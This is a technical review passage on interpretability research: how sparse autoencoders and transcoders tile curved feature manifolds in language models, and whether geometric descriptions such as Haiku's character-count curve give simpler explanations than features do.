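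Bhalla and colleagues first produced these outcomes on synthetic data. They placed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they kept about four features. With fewer, they split each shape across features shared with other shapes, and with many more, they diluted the shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a similar test in which a TopK SAE recovered about 53% of the variance of each shape, while dictionaries that select features in blocks recovered 93 to 97%.

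Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: standard L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They studied quantities such as temperature, age, colour and year, using short sentences that each stated one value. For each manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime. Some of the features for years track the decade, while others respond to the last digit and are active once every ten years, so one feature covers many separate points on the curve.

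The definition of capture is strict for an ordinary SAE. Activations cannot be negative, so two features cannot reach every point on a circle around the origin, and even the compact solutions that Michaud and colleagues found used about two features per dimension. Part of the excess in features therefore comes from the design of SAEs. The published average combines different manifolds and SAE types, so it is hard to tell how much of the excess has other causes for any particular quantity.

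If a manifold is spread over many features, researchers need some way of finding the features that belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped them by the similarity of their directions, but features that cover distant parts of a curve may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues used the pattern of which features are active together, fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature $i$ has a state $s_i$ of +1 if active and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole pattern is

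$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Captured manifolds should produce mostly positive couplings, and shattered ones mostly negative couplings. The couplings are strong in both cases, so the method groups features by coupling strength and ignores sign.

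When applied to one BatchTopK SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison with other grouping methods was small, with three hand-picked features for each of three manifolds, and a simpler measure of how often features are active together did about as well. The method works least well under dilution, where it is most needed, because dilution mixes positive and negative couplings and makes the groups less distinct. Each group then needs a further check that it has low-dimensional structure. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround until there are dictionaries designed to find manifolds.

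### Labels, steering and repeated training

Researchers usually label features one at a time. When several features tile one quantity, each label can be accurate while the set of labels is misleading. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of two features labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". They lie at opposite ends of one temperature curve, but a reader couldn't tell that from the labels. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble with Haiku. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring their activity on text wrapped at known widths.

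Curvature also complicates steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its state. If a state lies on one of the circle's 24 features, adding the neighbouring feature at full strength turns the state only halfway towards that neighbour and almost doubles its length. To move the state along the circle, researchers have to reduce one feature as they increase the next. Bhalla and colleagues think this helps explain why steering with single features is often unreliable. When they moved Llama's state between the average positions for successive temperatures, the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly.

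Tiling may also help explain why SAEs differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect this if a manifold has many equally good tilings. When they compared different SAEs on the points of a single manifold, the activations matched well even though the features' directions did not.

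Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested a related idea with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. About 10% of features almost never reappeared in another run, but the subspace they spanned together did reappear. The researchers reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently in each run.

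This shows that tiling could cause instability, but it probably doesn't show that tiling causes most of it. In GPT-2, the unstable features spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions, far more than any single manifold studied so far, and they mostly responded to punctuation and word fragments. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, even though that penalty also rewards tiling.

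### Whether "canonical" and "diluted" conflict

Gurnee and colleagues call the way features tile the count canonical because it is similar in dictionaries of different sizes. Bhalla and colleagues call a manifold diluted if the sparse autoencoder spreads it over many overlapping features. The two findings are compatible because dictionaries of different sizes could all divide a curve in a similar but wasteful way.

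Haiku's count features don't fit neatly into any of Bhalla's categories. There are ten features for six dimensions, which rules out capture, but the excess is small. For most counts, only two features are active, and activity passes from one feature to the next along the line, which is closer to shattering. Bhalla and colleagues score a group by the average sign of its couplings, from −1 for complete shattering to +1 for capture. If neighbouring count features had positive couplings and all other pairs had negative ones, the ten would score −0.6.

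Gurnee and colleagues used their ten features to rebuild only the average state at each count, so their result gives little evidence about how many other features carry some information about the count. Bhalla and colleagues instead counted the features needed to explain differences among individual prompts. Their SAEs had up to 65,536 features and covered one layer of Llama, whereas Haiku's crosscoder has ten million features shared across layers.

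Sinii and Balagansky have found features in published SAEs for Llama that each respond to one stretch of a line, so Llama's own character count would allow a direct comparison. Researchers could measure how many features it takes to explain the variation in that count, then check whether larger SAEs divide it at the same places.

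## Whether the geometric explanation is simpler

Ten features and one curve can both describe Haiku's character count, but Gurnee and colleagues think that researchers who stop at the features pay a "complexity tax". They end up with an explanation that is true but more complicated than it needs to be. The argument has four steps:

1. Dictionary learning can find a true description of a model's computation automatically.
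2. That description breaks the computation into more pieces than necessary.
3. Where researchers can parametrise the underlying quantity, a geometric description is simpler.
4. The field therefore needs methods that find such structure without a researcher naming the quantity in advance.

The idea of a tax appeared two months before the linebreaking study, in Olah's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), which separates two worries about transcoders. The first is that a transcoder may not be faithful, meaning that it may not capture the mechanism the model uses. The second is that its explanation may not be simple, as when many separate features accurately approximate a feature manifold. Olah called the second problem a tax on understanding and worried more about the first. The complexity-tax argument assumes that the features are faithful.

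### Whether the features are true

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the mechanism without features, partly to test whether features were useful. They used probes and swapped activations between prompts, but made little progress. They trained some probes to detect a combination of current position and line width, two quantities that Haiku represents separately. They did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. Their first probes were also linear regressions, which fit a single direction. They doubt they could have understood the mechanism without features.

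This is good evidence that features help researchers find things, but an inaccurate description of the model can also do that. Better evidence for the count features comes from checks that did not depend on the dictionary, such as replacing the average state for one count with the average for another.

A transcoder can produce the same outputs as a layer but compute them differently. In Olah's example, the layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer with data in which one input, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this input and produced the whole output at once. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active feature than for three. But the layer processes that input like any other, so anyone interpreting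 the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised it. Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input, though only in this toy problem.

Georg Lange and three co-authors described a related failure in February 2026, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. A cross-layer transcoder is a transcoder whose features can contribute to the outputs of their own layer and later layers. Lange and colleagues built by hand a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second combines the results. Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table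 that wrote the final answer directly.

The usual penalty encourages such shortcuts. The penalty for one feature that writes equally strongly to $N$ layers is about $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty for a feature that writes to one layer, whereas the penalty for $N$ separate features is $N$ times as large.

The evidence from real models is less clear. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT licence, a widely copied software licence. Transcoders trained on each layer separately had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. Since nobody knows the true mechanism, the researchers accept that the cross-layer version could be correct.

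Some readers questioned whether the failure matters. One pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function anyway. Lange replied that the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to "teach us how the original model solved the task", so perfect reconstruction is not enough. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange thought this was worth testing but argued that two different circuits can agree on every input, just as two methods of multiplication do.

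The later *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) only partly fits Lange's account. It describes a cross-layer transcoder, trained on Qwen3 8B, that activates 360 features per token and can distribute them freely over 36 layers. The early layers received more features than their difficulty seemed to require, which fits the idea that writing to later layers from early ones takes few active features. But the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, received the most. In attribution graphs for 100 prompts, about 62% of the influence on the output passed from the prompt through features alone. The rest came from error nodes, so the description was incomplete even if every feature was faithful.

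The linebreaking features may still be accurate. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, which reconstructs the model's states. Olah considers this safer than modelling computation, because features that explain a state accurately do not mislead researchers about what it contains. But the edges of an attribution graph are claims about computation, so they need separate evidence. In the linebreaking study, the weights of the boundary heads provide that evidence for the comparison of count and width.

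### Counting the pieces

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the features are the more complicated description, but they do not measure complexity. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten features tile the character count and ten more tile the line width. A boundary head, which signals that the line is nearly full, then has 10 × 10 = 100 interactions between features, and three such heads have 300. The geometric description of the same three heads has two curves and three offsets.

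This comparison is unfair to the feature explanation, because the geometric explanation also has to specify the curves and the rotation. The count subspace takes six directions, compared with ten for the features. A curve through 150 points in six dimensions takes 900 coordinates, unless a formula can replace them. If the width curve also occupies six dimensions, a head's effect on the two subspaces is a 6 × 6 matrix, which has 36 entries rather than 100.

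The matrix reduces to a single offset only if the curves are built from sines and cosines, as Haiku's nearly are. Six dimensions have room for three frequencies $\omega_1, \omega_2, \omega_3$, and moving the count forward by $\varepsilon$ rotates each pair of coordinates:

$$(\cos\omega_k c,\ \sin\omega_k c)\ \to\ (\cos\omega_k(c+\varepsilon),\ \sin\omega_k(c+\varepsilon))$$

Once the frequencies are known, $\varepsilon$ determines all three rotations. For an irregular curve, researchers would need the whole matrix, and the geometric description would be only moderately shorter than the table of features.

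The features also look simpler on a single prompt. Usually about two count features are active, and if two width features are also active, there are only four interactions to explain. Comparing prompts is harder because lines of 20 and 100 characters activate different count features. Their attribution graphs may have no count features in common even though the model follows the same rule.

A researcher can see the rule only after working out which features belong together and putting them in order. The large entries in the table of 100 interactions should then form a band beside the diagonal. The researcher could describe that band without plotting a curve, so much of the simplification comes from grouping and ordering the features. The curve adds an explanation of why one rule works at every width.

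Transcoders could increase the tax because their features represent steps of computation. If ten features tile a layer's input quantity and ten tile its output quantity, up to 100 edges may connect them across different prompts. Doubling both sets raises the maximum to 400. The linebreaking study did not test this, since its features came from a crosscoder and the comparison it examined most closely happens in attention heads. But Gurnee and colleagues also shared transcoder graphs of a linebreaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, which other researchers could use to start testing it.

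An example from Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) makes the tax easier to see. In one subspace, words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Reconstructing this subspace takes 23 SAE features, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor", the names of parties in legal opinions, and the sides of triangles. Many of the labels mention words containing "or", so a reader might suspect that spelling was involved, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire chose this example to illustrate its case, so the example doesn't show how often labels fail this badly.

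### Where a curve is available

Gurnee and colleagues limit their claim to quantities that researchers can parametrise. The geometric work took them a lot of time, and they expect it to be difficult for concepts more complex than a known continuous variable. Their own explanation combines curves for the counting with features for semantic steps such as choosing the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues did find signs of similar curves elsewhere in Haiku. In large synthetic tables, the model's representations of row and column numbers showed the same ringing as the character count, and traced a shape like the seam of a baseball. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for such structure in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They studied the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the size of numbers,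 rounded down to a power of ten. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they averaged the model's states for each value and applied PCA. They also searched published SAEs for the Gemma models.

| Quantity | Components for 90% of variance | Best probe score on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Table column | 1 | 98–99.6% accuracy |
| Indentation | 2–3 | about 94% accuracy |
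| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Size of number | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

Bracket depth had the clearest features. In Gemma 2 2B, up to 15 of the 20 features that varied most with depth were selective, meaning that their peak activation was more than three times their average. One detected a depth of zero, another became more active as depth increased, and a third peaked at the greatest depth. The probes that scored 53–57% on new data scored at least 99% on their training data. Chance is about 9%, so the models' states contain some information about depth, but Bassi and Tomar warn that their probes relied heavily on shortcuts from particular tokens.

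The bracket result is also weak evidence for a curve. The averages lie close to a straight line if one component accounts for over 90% of the variance among them. In the layer of Gemma 2 2B that Bassi and Tomar plotted, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and the average for depth zero was separate from them. This looks more like a detector for being outside all brackets than a fine-grained measure of depth, and a set of selective features can make the representation seem more orderly than it is.

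Bassi and Tomar found no coherent manifold for the size of numbers. The averages had no clear order, and the features' activity rose and fell erratically. They also stress that none of the top features increased or decreased steadily with size, but this matters less, since most features in a good tiling peak somewhere in the middle. The models may represent numbers another way, such as by their digits. Gurnee and colleagues had similarly failed at first because they probed for quantities that Haiku did not represent cleanly.

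Bassi and Tomar propose that clean one-dimensional manifolds appear when the model can compute a quantity from the current token alone. Bracket depth cannot be computed this way, since a closing bracket looks the same at every depth. Haiku's character count can't be either, because it depends on every token since the line break.

Their study provides little evidence about whether models compute by rotating curves. Their "twist score" measures how much an attention head changes the distances between the average states. A pure rotation leaves those distances unchanged, so it would score zero, even though rotation is the main operation in the boundary heads. In their interventions, they tested whether probes could still read the quantity but did not measure the models' output.

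### Methods that look for shapes

Gurnee and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof rather than a general method. They had features to guide them and knew how to vary line widths, and they want methods that can find feature manifolds without such help. Manifolds are only one way to reduce the tax, and they also suggest looking for hierarchies of features or large-scale structure in a model's weights.

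Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that interpretability should treat geometric objects, as well as directions, as its basic units. Goodfire regards geometric structures as the "data structures" of neural networks. Features would then be only a partial view of these structures, whereas Gurnee and colleagues consider the two descriptions equally true. The two groups are not entirely independent, since Bhalla's co-authors Owen Lewis and Tom McGrath reviewed a draft of the linebreaking paper, as did Eric Michaud, whose work on SAE scaling also came from Goodfire. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real representations meet the mathematical definition.

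Goodfire's best case for the stronger view comes from a small model that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's states for different car positions lie along a curve. When the researchers moved the state along this curve, the car moved smoothly in the predicted image. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image often became garbled or the car jumped somewhere else. The linebreaking study lacked this kind of off-curve test, though the car model is much simpler than the one in that study.

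Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions instead of searching for single directions. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions of local variation, the columns of a matrix $W_k$. The method describes a state $x$ in that region as

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $z$ gives the position within the region. Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Steering towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE features in most of their tests, often by a factor of two.

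Using regions does not remove the complexity of describing a concept in many pieces, because a complex concept such as emotion typically spans several neighbouring regions. The method's largest models have about 352,000 vectors, counting both the centres and the local directions. The method may also be a poor fit for character counts, because a state holds the count together with the topic, the grammar and much else. Unless one region covered all those contexts, many regions would need their own copy of the count curve.

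Bilinear autoencoders change what a single feature can detect. Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis had presented them as a way to find manifolds in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, offer them as an answer to the problem that Bhalla and colleagues raised. Where an ordinary SAE feature starts from one weighted sum of a state's coordinates, a bilinear feature adds up squared projections:

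$$z = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot x)^2$$

If the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular and both weights are 1, every point on a circle of radius $r$ in their plane gives $z = r^2$, so one feature responds equally to the whole circle instead of a single arc. The two projections show where on the circle the state lies.

Dooms and colleagues found that features combining several directions reconstructed language-model activations better than features with one direction each. One of the examples they picked out from Qwen 3.5 is a feature for years. But computing these features involves squaring, which discards the sign, so they cannot distinguish a state from its exact opposite. A single feature can also describe only simple shapes, such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids. Researchers might use one to find the subspace that contains Haiku's count curve, but they would still have to trace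 the curve and discover that it represents the number of characters.

Goodfire says that finding manifolds is only half the problem, because researchers also need to know what a model does with them. The methods of Shafran and Dooms describe a model's states. In the linebreaking study, much of the simplification came from the next step, finding that an attention head rotates one curve to match another.

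### Describing features by their connections

Kauvar's later work shows another way to make features easier to understand. In a May 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas L. Turner kept features as their units of analysis but described each one partly by the later features it affects. They ranked these connections by the weights between features, adjusted for how often the features are active together.

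Their main example uses two cross-layer transcoder features that are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and favour words related to it, so the usual descriptions hardly distinguish them. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green", and the second to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

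They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the correct feature from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the passages that most strongly activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature directly promoted improved the score slightly, to 0.446, while adding the downstream connections instead improved it more, to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, the score was 0.355. The test was small, and even the best score was far from zero.
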